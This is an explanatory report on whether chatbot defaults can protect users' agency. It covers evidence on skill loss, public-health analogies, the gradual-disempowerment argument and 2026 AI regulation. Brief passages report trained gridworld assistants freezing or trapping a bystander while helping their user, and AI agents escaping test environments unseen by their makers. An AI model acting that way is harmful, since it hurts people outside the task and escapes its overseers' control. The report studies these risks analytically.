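People who use chatbots every day often feel that they have more agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, conducted between April and June 2025 through diaries, interviews, and visits to homes and offices. The most common experience was feeling better able to shape one's own life. Users described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and handling other people better. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions.

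Errors didn't stop these people from using chatbots. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who was given an invented investment figure said he had never trusted the chatbot. These people would have learned nothing new from a warning that chatbots make mistakes.

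People with unstable lives felt they gained the most from chatbots, and they also used them with fewer limits and for more sensitive matters. This fits the argument for defaults quite well, because people who feel they gain the most have the least reason to turn on an optional protection. It would also make sense if people with little other support really do benefit the most. The study had only 51 participants, no comparison group, and nobody who had given up on chatbots, so it can't show which explanation is right. Several participants worried about their own use. One caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb".

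### Trials of skill and reliance

Randomized trials can show whether people who feel more capable really are. In the most relevant one, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practiced math in fall 2023 with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a guarded version, or no AI. The guarded version had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

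During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well. The students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

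This trial is the best evidence that a default can protect a skill, since the students didn't have to choose the guarded version. But the teachers' solutions also made the guarded tutor more accurate, so the hints may not explain the whole result. The tutor prevented a harm but produced no clear gain on the exam. The students also couldn't switch to the plain chatbot during the sessions, as they easily could at home, so the trial tested something closer to fixed behavior than to a default that people can turn off.

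Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. An assistant that explains more by default might therefore help, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

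### The missing outcome

Both trials tested people without AI right after the practice or coding task. Nobody has followed people for years to see whether a default leaves them better at judging and deciding for themselves. Road safety researchers could measure results by counting deaths, which are easy to define. Chatbot benchmark scores are more like crash tests with dummies, which led NHTSA to greatly overestimate the benefits of airbags.

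A large developer could run a much better test by randomly giving some new users an agency-preserving default and others a plain chatbot, then following up with a sample from each group a year later. The follow-up could measure how well people worked unaided in areas they had said they cared about, and whether they still stood by the major decisions they had discussed with the chatbot. The comparison would have to include everyone who started with the default, even those who switched it off or left for a competitor, because the people who dropped it may be the ones it was meant to protect.

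## Whether agency can be protected without asking people to act

Injury researchers prefer measures that ask as little of people as possible. That makes sense for bodies, because nobody has to stay in practice at being cushioned by an airbag. Judgment may be different. If people get worse at deciding when they stop doing it, the feature that makes an airbag reliable would make it a poor model for protecting agency. The objection goes like this:

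1. Passive protection works because it asks nothing of the person it protects.
2. Agency consists partly in acting and judging, and people stay good at these by doing them.
3. A measure that asks nothing of people gives them no practice.
4. Therefore, a fully passive measure can keep a body safe, but it can't by itself keep a person practiced in deciding.

Step 1 comes from injury research. The rest is a reconstruction, though legal scholars have raised similar worries about technology that enforces rules.

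Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, describes agency as a capacity to know the world, deliberate about it and control one's actions. He points out that people can have this capacity without always exercising it. A chess player who takes a month off can still play chess. The objection therefore depends on the empirical claim that long disuse weakens judgment, and nobody knows how long that takes or which kinds of judgment it affects. The Turkish tutoring trial showed that students can learn less when a chatbot does the work, but this doesn't show that people lose skills they already have.

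### Agency as a cost

Public health researchers who study diet and disease rank interventions much as injury researchers do. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, call an intervention "high-agency" if people must draw heavily on their own understanding, willpower, time or money to benefit from it. They want public health to rely mainly on low-agency interventions. Agency in this sense is what people must supply to be protected, which is almost the reverse of its role in the debate about AI, where it is the thing to be protected.

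The main example Adams and colleagues use is folic acid, which women need before and during pregnancy. A leaflet helps only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplements and takes them. If a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step, as Adams and colleagues assume for illustration, about 33 out of 100 are left after all five. If millers add folic acid to all flour, the only step is to keep eating foods made with it, so 80 out of 100 benefit.

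The same arithmetic explains why high-agency measures can widen inequality. Suppose better-off women have a 90 percent chance of completing each step and poorer women have an 80 percent chance. With the flour, the gap is 10 percentage points. With the leaflet, 59 percent of better-off women benefit compared with 33 percent of poorer women, a gap of 26 points.

These numbers are invented, but some real evidence supports the pattern. Adams and colleagues cite research in which information campaigns about folic acid worsened inequalities more than fortified food did. *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, a systematic review, concluded that low-agency measures tend to improve diets more than high-agency ones. It counts a discount at the till as low-agency and a cash-back offer as high-agency, because shoppers have to make an effort to claim the money.

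Governments often choose high-agency policies anyway. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* classified 312 English policies from 1992 to 2020 and found that 43 percent demanded a lot of individuals, while only 19 percent worked mainly by changing their surroundings. Most of that 19 percent were voluntary for the organizations responsible for carrying them out, such as food companies. Policies that require no action from the public still require someone else to act, as the long fight over airbags showed.

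Frieden (2010), in *A Framework for Public Health Action*, arranges interventions in a pyramid, with those likely to have the largest effect at the bottom:

| Level | Kind of intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Counseling and education | Advice to exercise more |
| Fourth | Continuing medical care | Drugs for high blood pressure |
| Third | One-time or infrequent protection | Vaccination |
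| Second | Changing the context so that the default is healthy | Fluoride in the water supply |
| Base | Social and economic conditions | Less poverty, better education |

At the second level, people would have to make a significant effort *not* to benefit. Frieden treats the need to urge people to behave better as a sign that nobody has made the healthy choice the default. Even with clear, personal advice from a doctor, which doubles the success rate, about 90 percent of smokers who want to quit fail.

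The second level isn't purely passive, since Frieden also puts motorcycle helmet laws and drunk-driving limits there. He recommends working at every level at once, partly because the levels reinforce each other. Condom education, for example, works better where condoms are easy to get.

This is a problem for some agency-preserving defaults. A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers is a high-agency intervention in Adams's sense, because the user has to work through the hints to benefit. Some users will drop out at each step. A student with a quiet room and a parent who knows algebra is more likely to finish than a student with neither. The public health evidence gives some reason to expect that such a default would help least where people have the least time and support.

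Public health need not be hostile to agency in the ordinary sense. Adams and colleagues reject the idea that low-agency measures must limit free choice. A subsidy for fruit and vegetables requires very little effort from poor parents and gives them a choice they couldn't previously afford. The base of Frieden's pyramid includes better education, which presumably makes people better able to run their own lives. Frieden and Adams's group both want to save people effort, but neither claims that people are better off making fewer decisions.

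### The car that makes its driver good

The sociologist Bruno Latour thought that devices could take over moral work as well as physical work. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he describes getting into his car in a bad mood and deciding to break the law by not wearing his seat belt. A light flashed and an alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he buckled up. He asks whether the morality was in him or in the car.

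The designs then become more coercive. He has a mechanic disconnect an interlock that stops the car from starting. Engineers then come up with a belt that straps him in as he closes the door, and he writes, "I cannot be bad anymore," because he has no practical way to avoid wearing it.

Latour calls the transfer of work from people to things "delegation". A hotel can train every guest to close the door, pay a porter to do it, or install a mechanical door closer. Unlike a porter, who needs continual supervision, the door closer needs little more than oil. But delegation can also put new demands on people. If the spring is too strong, the door slams, and visitors have to learn to get through it quickly. Early airbags also put a demand on people, since they were safe only for those who sat far enough back.

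Latour concludes that the total amount of morality increases as devices take on more of it. That is plausible for the driver and the car together, because together they obey the law more often. But their better compliance is little evidence about the driver alone, who may not reach for the belt in an older car. This hardly matters with seat belts, because people wear them to survive a crash, not to become better people. It would matter much more if someone had delegated the decision whether to forgive a friend.

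In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2006) considers what happens when technology removes the option to disobey. He compares two imaginary communities. One governs mainly through rules that people can break, while the other designs its products, places and even people so that only approved conduct is possible. Only citizens of the first community can help decide what the rules are and then choose whether to follow them.

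Brownsword takes his main example from *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent teenager, Alex, to feel ill at the thought of violence. The prison chaplain accepts that Alex no longer does wrong but objects that he can no longer make moral choices. Brownsword mostly agrees, but won't say it is better for Alex to choose wrong than to be conditioned to do right. Alex's victims also have lives to lead, and people need to be reasonably safe before they can pursue plans of their own.

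One alternative to disabling Alex is to protect his victims. Brownsword imagines a light, permanent flak jacket that makes an attack feel like hitting a brick wall. Alex could still choose to attack, but nobody would get hurt. This is passive protection in Haddon's sense, and it leaves everyone's choices open. The objection is that Alex would never learn why violence is wrong if his violence never did any harm. Brownsword thinks the idea deserves more thought and doesn't reach a firm conclusion.

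Brownsword worries about people losing options, so his concern doesn't transfer neatly to chatbots. A chatbot that answers every question leaves its users free to think for themselves, and the danger is that they won't bother. His argument can also count against protecting agency too firmly. If a developer fixed a chatbot's behavior so that it never gave a direct answer, people with good reasons for wanting one would lose that option.

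A default is less vulnerable to this, because people can refuse it. *NUDGING FOR HEALTH* reports that deaths fell by 25 percent after hospital ventilators were set to pump less air into patients' lungs by default. Doctors could still choose a different volume. They had tended to keep the old default too, so the change didn't introduce a new bias. But the protection came from the ventilators, and the example gives no reason to think that doctors got better at choosing settings.

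### Safety without control

The extreme case is a driverless car that never crashes, which Lucy includes in a thought experiment about replacing law with technology. A speed limit is a rule backed by the threat of punishment, so it relies on drivers' ability to understand it and decide whether to obey. A car that can't exceed the limit makes that decision unnecessary. An infallible driverless car goes further by making careless driving impossible, and it would prevent injuries almost perfectly.

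Lucy thinks a society that regulated everything this way would probably contain less human agency. To show that the claim makes sense, he borrows a way of measuring freedom from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter:

freedom = actions a person is free to do / (actions they are free to do + actions they are unfree to do)

In an example Lucy adapts from Carter, one person can walk down a street, take a neighbor's orange juice and drink it, and walk away. An electronic barrier stops a second person from taking the juice, so that person can do only two of the three actions. On this measure, the loss counts even though the second person has lost only the chance to steal.

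The formula is of limited use for judging the driverless car. Its passengers can no longer steer, brake or speed, but people who can't drive can now make trips alone. Whether the total goes up or down depends on which actions we list and how finely we divide them. Lucy recognizes significant practical difficulties. The formula also counts what people can do at a given time, so it can miss a slow decline in how well they would do it.

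It seems more useful to ask which decisions the passenger has given up. Someone who tells a self-driving car to go to their sister's house no longer controls how they get there, but they still chose the destination. They may forget how to drive, which would matter if the car sometimes needed them to take over but would otherwise be a fairly minor loss. The loss would be much more serious if the car also decided whom they should visit.

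The objection is therefore stronger when a person has a chatbot decide whether they should leave their husband than when they have it write a spreadsheet formula. The person who wants a formula has already decided what to do, much like the passenger going to see their sister, and is delegating only the means rather than the decision itself.

### What passive measures can protect

Agency can mean a capacity or an outcome, and the replies to the objection differ in which they protect. Sturgeon and colleagues treat agency as a capacity. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their idea of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. In their example, someone short of time asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear a forest they want to save. If the comment misstates their view, the outcome is bad, even though they could have written a better one themselves. Conversely,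 a chatbot might write exactly what someone believes for years while that person becomes less able to put it into words.

One reply is that protection can free people's effort for choices that matter more to them. Lucy accepts that this would be a clear advantage if anyone could guarantee it, but he doubts it will happen, because the companies behind most of the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. People may also spend the time they save on nothing in particular. Still, a single parent who no longer has to struggle with an insurance form may have more energy for deciding where the children should go to school. The help improves outcomes directly, but it protects the parent's capacity to decide only if the parent uses that energy to make decisions.

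Another reply is that a passive measure can protect the conditions for agency without exercising agency for anyone. People need accurate information, real options and enough time. A chatbot that by default doesn't invent facts or manipulate its users gives them some of this without asking them to do anything, much as a clean water supply does, but the user still has to make the decision. Brownsword's point that people need a secure setting before they can pursue their plans is most useful here. Passive protection can protect outcomes and the opportunity to use a capacity, but it can't make anyone use that capacity.

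The tutor that withholds answers meets the objection differently, by making the user act. This protects the user's ability to do the work, though today's result is sometimes slower or worse. The objection still partly holds, because the protection starts without any action by the user but then depends on the user's effort.

| Reply | Does it protect the outcome? | Does it protect the capacity? |
|---|---|---|
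| Free people's effort for other choices | Usually | Only if they use the effort to decide things |
| Protect information, options and time | Yes, if people use them | It gives them the opportunity, but no practice |
| Withhold the answer | Not always in the short run | Yes, if they do the work |

The objection is right that practice requires some action. But it doesn't rule out passive protection for the things people need in order to decide, or a default that gets them to practice without their having to look for it. Sharma and colleagues also caution that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily a problem. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to defer, so a default shouldn't treat every request for a decision as a threat to agency.

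### A test case: voting

Voting is a useful test because it is an exercise of agency that governments have tried to support in several ways. Automatic registration is a passive measure, compulsory voting is a mandate on individuals, and a turnout drive is persuasion. Applying these labels from injury prevention to elections is an extrapolation.

Under automatic registration, the state uses records it already holds to put eligible people on the electoral roll unless they decline. This registers people, but they still have to vote. Oregon began doing it with driver records in 2016, and fewer than half of the people added this way voted that November. That share doesn't measure the effect on turnout, because some of them would have registered and voted anyway. It is, however, an example of how a passive measure can complete one step and leave the next to the person, just as a car comes with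 a seat belt that the occupant has to buckle.

Compulsory voting raises turnout much more than turnout drives, which rarely add more than a few percentage points. Australia introduced it for federal elections in 1924, and turnout rose from under 60 percent in 1922 to over 90 percent in 1925. This looks much like the record of seat belts, where laws increased use far more than advice did.

Voter turnout is a worse measure of agency than seat belt use is of safety. A seat belt works just as well for someone who wears it only to avoid a fine. But someone who votes to avoid a fine may have thought hard about the choice or just ticked the first box, and a secret ballot makes it impossible to check. Compulsory voting might get some people to follow politics more closely, but higher turnout isn't evidence that it does.

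A fully passive version of voting would have software predict how each citizen would vote and cast the ballot for them. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, which covers actions taken on a person's behalf, a ballot that matched the citizen's values would not count as disempowering in itself. Even if the predictions were perfect, though, most people would presumably think something had gone badly wrong, because no citizen would have had to make up their mind. The state can safely automate registration because it is only a condition for voting, but automating the choice would replace the judgment an election is supposed to record.

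## Why protecting individual users may not protect political power

Agency-preserving defaults work on one conversation at a time, so they may miss a loss of political power. Someone can think hard about an election, vote for the candidate they prefer, and still have almost no influence if the government doesn't need anything from them. Under the definition that Sharma and colleagues used to study conversations with Claude, a person who values close friendships, sees their social life accurately and keeps making an effort isn't situationally disempowered, even if all their friends have moved away. By the same reasoning, citizens with accurate beliefs, values of their own and actions that fit those values wouldn't be situationally disempowered, even if they had no political power.

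### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

1. The economy, the state and culture serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need their work, money and cooperation.
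3. If AI can do what people do, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it easier to lose influence in the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or change outcomes, perhaps permanently.

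Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Pay for labor has been about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run programs, and serve as soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live off oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less answerable to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't settle what would happen elsewhere. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, although it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

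Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins the community of its believers tends to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideologies even if few people believed in them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy system may not correct a failing one, because the links between systems can carry harm as easily as help. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence legislators and public attitudes. Harm can also spread without anyone planning it, since each company or government may only be trying to keep up with its competitors.

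The later steps depend heavily on the third. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. If some essential work still needs people, they will keep some bargaining power, and the later steps will be much less certain.

### Proposed remedies and a critique

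Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. The limits include required human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They expect these limits to be stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

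Proposals for strengthening people's influence include faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate could keep up with negotiations that move too fast for people. But because it would act on the person's behalf, it faces the objection that agency requires people to act for themselves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticizes this kind of scenario for treating the public as passive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or status may organize, strike or revolt, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.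 He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. There are already some signs of a reaction. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centers.

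This seems like a good objection to the claim that people will drift into powerlessness without much of a fight, but it is weaker as a prediction that they will win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. A writers' strike also works because studios need writers, and AI might remove that need. Resistance is therefore most promising early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

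### A country where everyone has a good assistant

Suppose every citizen of a country has an AI assistant that is honest, offers hints and leaves important decisions to them. The country starts with 100 units of income a year, of which 60 are wages and 40 are returns to capital, and it taxes both at 30 percent. AI then doubles total income to 200 but cuts wages to 20, and the government makes up the workers' losses with cash payments. The initial wage share is close to the American one, but the other numbers are invented.

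| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Returns to capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 12 | 54 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Workers' wages after tax | 42 | 14 |
| Government payments to workers | 0 | 28 |
| Workers' total income | 42 | 42 |
| Left for other government spending | 30 | 32 |

Workers have as much money as before, and the government has slightly more to spend on everything else. But two-thirds of the workers' income now comes from the government, which gets only a tenth of its revenue from their wages. A general strike would once have seriously threatened public finances, but now it might barely affect them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less.

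Few of these changes happen through a worker's conversation with an assistant. A manager considering whether to replace the company's accountants may ask an assistant for advice. A good default leaves the decision to the manager, but the accountants aren't part of that conversation. Once the company's AI systems are exchanging invoices with another company's systems, there may be no user to protect. The tax base then shifts to capital because wages fall and profits rise, regardless of how assistants treat their users.

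The assistants matter more when people try to understand what is happening and respond to it. A laid-off accountant might ask whether a proposed tax would help her, and an honest, balanced answer could affect her vote. Legislators also use assistants, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. A default that makes a legislator think through a bill would therefore protect more than that legislator's own judgment.

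Sharma and colleagues suggest another way individual conversations could matter. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work doesn't reflect human values, economically and culturally important work will drift away from those values. A default that kept the human members' judgment in the work could slow this drift, but if it also made the team less efficient, the team might lose contracts to faster competitors.

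### A Haddon matrix for disempowerment

The Haddon matrix is a more systematic way to look for what the assistants miss. Nobody seems to have published one for disempowerment, so this one was made for this report, with several entries taken from Kulveit and colleagues' remedies. The AI system takes the place of the vehicle, and the phases are before, during and after AI replaces people in some important role. The words in parentheses show whether an agency-preserving default covers the cell.

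| Phase | Person | AI system | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Skills, knowledge of politics, savings (partly) | Honest answers, hints, no manipulation (yes) | Taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI owning assets (no) |
| During | Noticing the change, voting, organizing (partly) | Leaving decisions to users, making AI decisions understandable (partly) | Unions, elections, required human oversight (no) |
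| After | Ability to take the work back (partly) | A way to switch the system off or replace it (no) |  Courts, secure incomes, power to reverse the change (no) |

A default fully covers one of the table's nine cells and partly covers four. It can help someone keep a skill or understand a ballot measure, but it can't give them savings or a union. It can affect the institutions column only indirectly, through what better-informed people do.

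Missing cells mattered less for cars. An airbag works no matter how the crash began, so one good measure in the middle row can make up for failures in the top row. It's hard to find a measure that would protect political power as reliably, whatever the cause of the loss. One candidate is giving every citizen a share of the capital. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital may not be enough during rapid growth, because England's landed aristocracy started far ahead of entrepreneurs and still lost power to them in the industrial revolution.

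### Relative power and bystanders

If every driver wears a seat belt, every driver is safer. Political influence is different because it partly depends on having more than someone else. If assistants make every citizen's letter to a senator twice as persuasive, no citizen gains influence relative to the others. If a company's assistant also makes its lobbying ten times as effective, citizens lose influence to the company, even though each has a better assistant than before.

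Independent judgment does have a collective benefit, though. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51 percent chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If they all copy one chatbot that has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority also has only a 51 percent chance. Real voters aren't fully independent, and many political questions have no right answer, but the theorem is a good reason to want millions of people to think for themselves. Their independent judgment still helps only if the government has to act on the result of the vote.

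An assistant can also help its user at someone else's expense, much as a tall, heavy vehicle can endanger pedestrians. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in gridworlds, simple simulations in which characters move around a grid. Each 5×5 grid contained a user, a bystander, walls, movable boxes and an assistant trained only to help the user.

They measured a character's empowerment by how much its next three moves affect what happens. If four equally likely sequences of moves lead to four different outcomes, the character has two bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same outcome, it has none. They then compared the bystander's empowerment, added up over a run with less weight on later steps, under two assistants:

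disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive number means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal and help with it |
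|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 percent | 61 percent |
| Move any box | 31 percent | 58 percent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 percent | 96 percent |

The assistants in the first column of results come closest to having an agency-preserving default, since their training rewarded them for giving the user more control. They still left the bystander worse off in 27 to 56 percent of layouts. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them never helped the user.

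The 96 percent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants trained on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants trained on empowerment could also freeze the bystander but disempowered the bystander much less often, so the choice of objective can matter a great deal.

Gridworld experiments can show that this kind of harm is possible without hostile intent and which objectives make it more likely in a controlled setting, but not how often it happens in real offices or governments. The percentages depend on how the researchers generated the layouts, and under their definition even a tiny loss counts as disempowerment. An assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50 percent, so most of the middling results are less alarming than they look. The simulated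 bystanders also never learned to work around the assistant or organize against it.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint training increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. A company may be reluctant to sell an assistant that helps its customers less in order to protect bystanders.

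### Opponents with something to gain

A guardrail protects against physical forces, whereas an agency-preserving default may have to withstand people who deliberately try to get around it. A government that prefers quiet citizens has a reason to try, and so does a company that profits when people stop asking questions. Either might pressure the developer to change the default, or offer people a more pleasant chatbot without it.

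Injury prevention has faced determined opponents too, including the carmakers who fought the airbag mandate. But the carmakers wanted to avoid a cost and didn't profit from the deaths. The field also covers violence, where an attacker can look for a way around a bulletproof vest. Computer security, where engineers test a system by trying to break it, might be a closer comparison.

Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that this difference is smaller than it first appears. Much of the drift they describe comes from pressure to save money and keep up with rivals, and the people involved may not oppose human influence. A rule that applied to all competitors could relieve some of that pressure without its supporters having to defeat anyone.

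### Counting lost influence

Road safety researchers can count deaths, but there is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Each of these could mislead. Laws, for example, may get more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. Voter turnout could mislead too, because it could stay high while elections mattered less.

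A slow loss of political influence would be much harder to notice than an AI agent escaping its test environment, and even those escapes are hard to count. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that the Commission had no overall picture of such incidents. She said officials had learned about some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

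We don't need a perfect measure of political power before acting to protect it. Haddon argued for cars that protected their occupants better before anyone had estimated how many lives such cars saved. Labor's share of income has been stable for so long that a large, lasting fall would be a useful warning, even if it didn't prove that people had lost political power. But we can't yet compare two AI defaults and say which preserves more political power, so nobody could produce an equivalent of NHTSA's estimates of lives saved.

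### Institutions that have to keep working

The airbag mandate survived a hostile administration because insurers, courts and Congress could still act, and road deaths didn't weaken any of them. Disempowerment, however, would weaken the institutions that are supposed to prevent it. If legislators depended on AI companies for revenue, advice and information, they would find those companies harder to regulate, and the problem could get harder to fix as it got worse.

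This is mainly a reason to act early. Courts, elections and regulators still work in many countries, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is currently possible to intervene. Jedlička adds that early choices about training and governance can have lasting effects on later models, which he calls "foundational imprints". If he is right, a default that developers adopt now could outlast the conditions that made it possible. But Claude's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell sharply between its 2024 and 2025 models, so a default may not last unless someone keeps checking it.

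### Who sets the default

A default meant to protect people's power also gives power to whoever writes it. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, more than the population of any country except India and China. Even if a rule leaves value judgments to the user, the company has to decide what counts as one. Companies and governments already shape these choices for their own reasons. Jedlička mentions Elon Musk's promotion of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests.

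Removing an agency-preserving default wouldn't remove this power, because a chatbot has to behave in some way when its user gives no instructions. A company that tells a billion people what to think about abortion uses more power than one whose chatbot sets out the arguments. A company can also limit its power by publishing its rules, letting people change them, and allowing outsiders to test whether the chatbot follows them.

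Voters would have more say if a government wrote the default, but only if they still had influence over that government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states could gain unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world if they became the main judges of acceptable communication. A law that bans particular harms, such as manipulation, therefore seems safer than one that prescribes how a chatbot should discuss politics.

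### Who could require such a default in late 2026

No major law seems to require chatbots to help adults keep thinking for themselves. Several governments can nevertheless influence how chatbots behave by default.

The European Union has some of the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their safety incidents. Virkkunen says investigations could follow. One weakness, according to an open letter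 that Uuk summarizes, is that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The rule closest to an agency-preserving default is the EU's ban on manipulative or deceptive AI techniques. It has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The ban could stop a chatbot from tricking people into depending on it, but a chatbot can do all of someone's thinking without deceiving them.

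In a newer ban, the EU has forbidden an AI function outright. Since December 2, 2026, companies have not been allowed to sell or operate AI systems in the EU that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban protects the people in the pictures without requiring them to do anything.

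The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, with no mention of users' judgment. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

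After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for the board committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could in principle test for manipulation or dependence too, if the companies asked.

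American states regulate much more of how chatbots talk. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, three already in force and nine taking effect in 2027. These laws mostly deal with telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), California passed a stricter law in September that makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

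The New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28 comes closest to mandating a default. From January 1, 2027, chatbots may not flatter minors, offer them "personal opinions", or claim to be an authority figure in their lives, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). Companies must apply the same rules to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) reports. The protection is therefore passive, because it stays in place until someone proves their age and a child doesn't have to ask for it.

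The law also shows how hard such rules are to write. It doesn't define flattery, and Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A chatbot tutor that says "good work" might be encouraging a student or breaking the law. The law has a more basic limitation when it comes to political power, because the people it protects most firmly are too young to vote.

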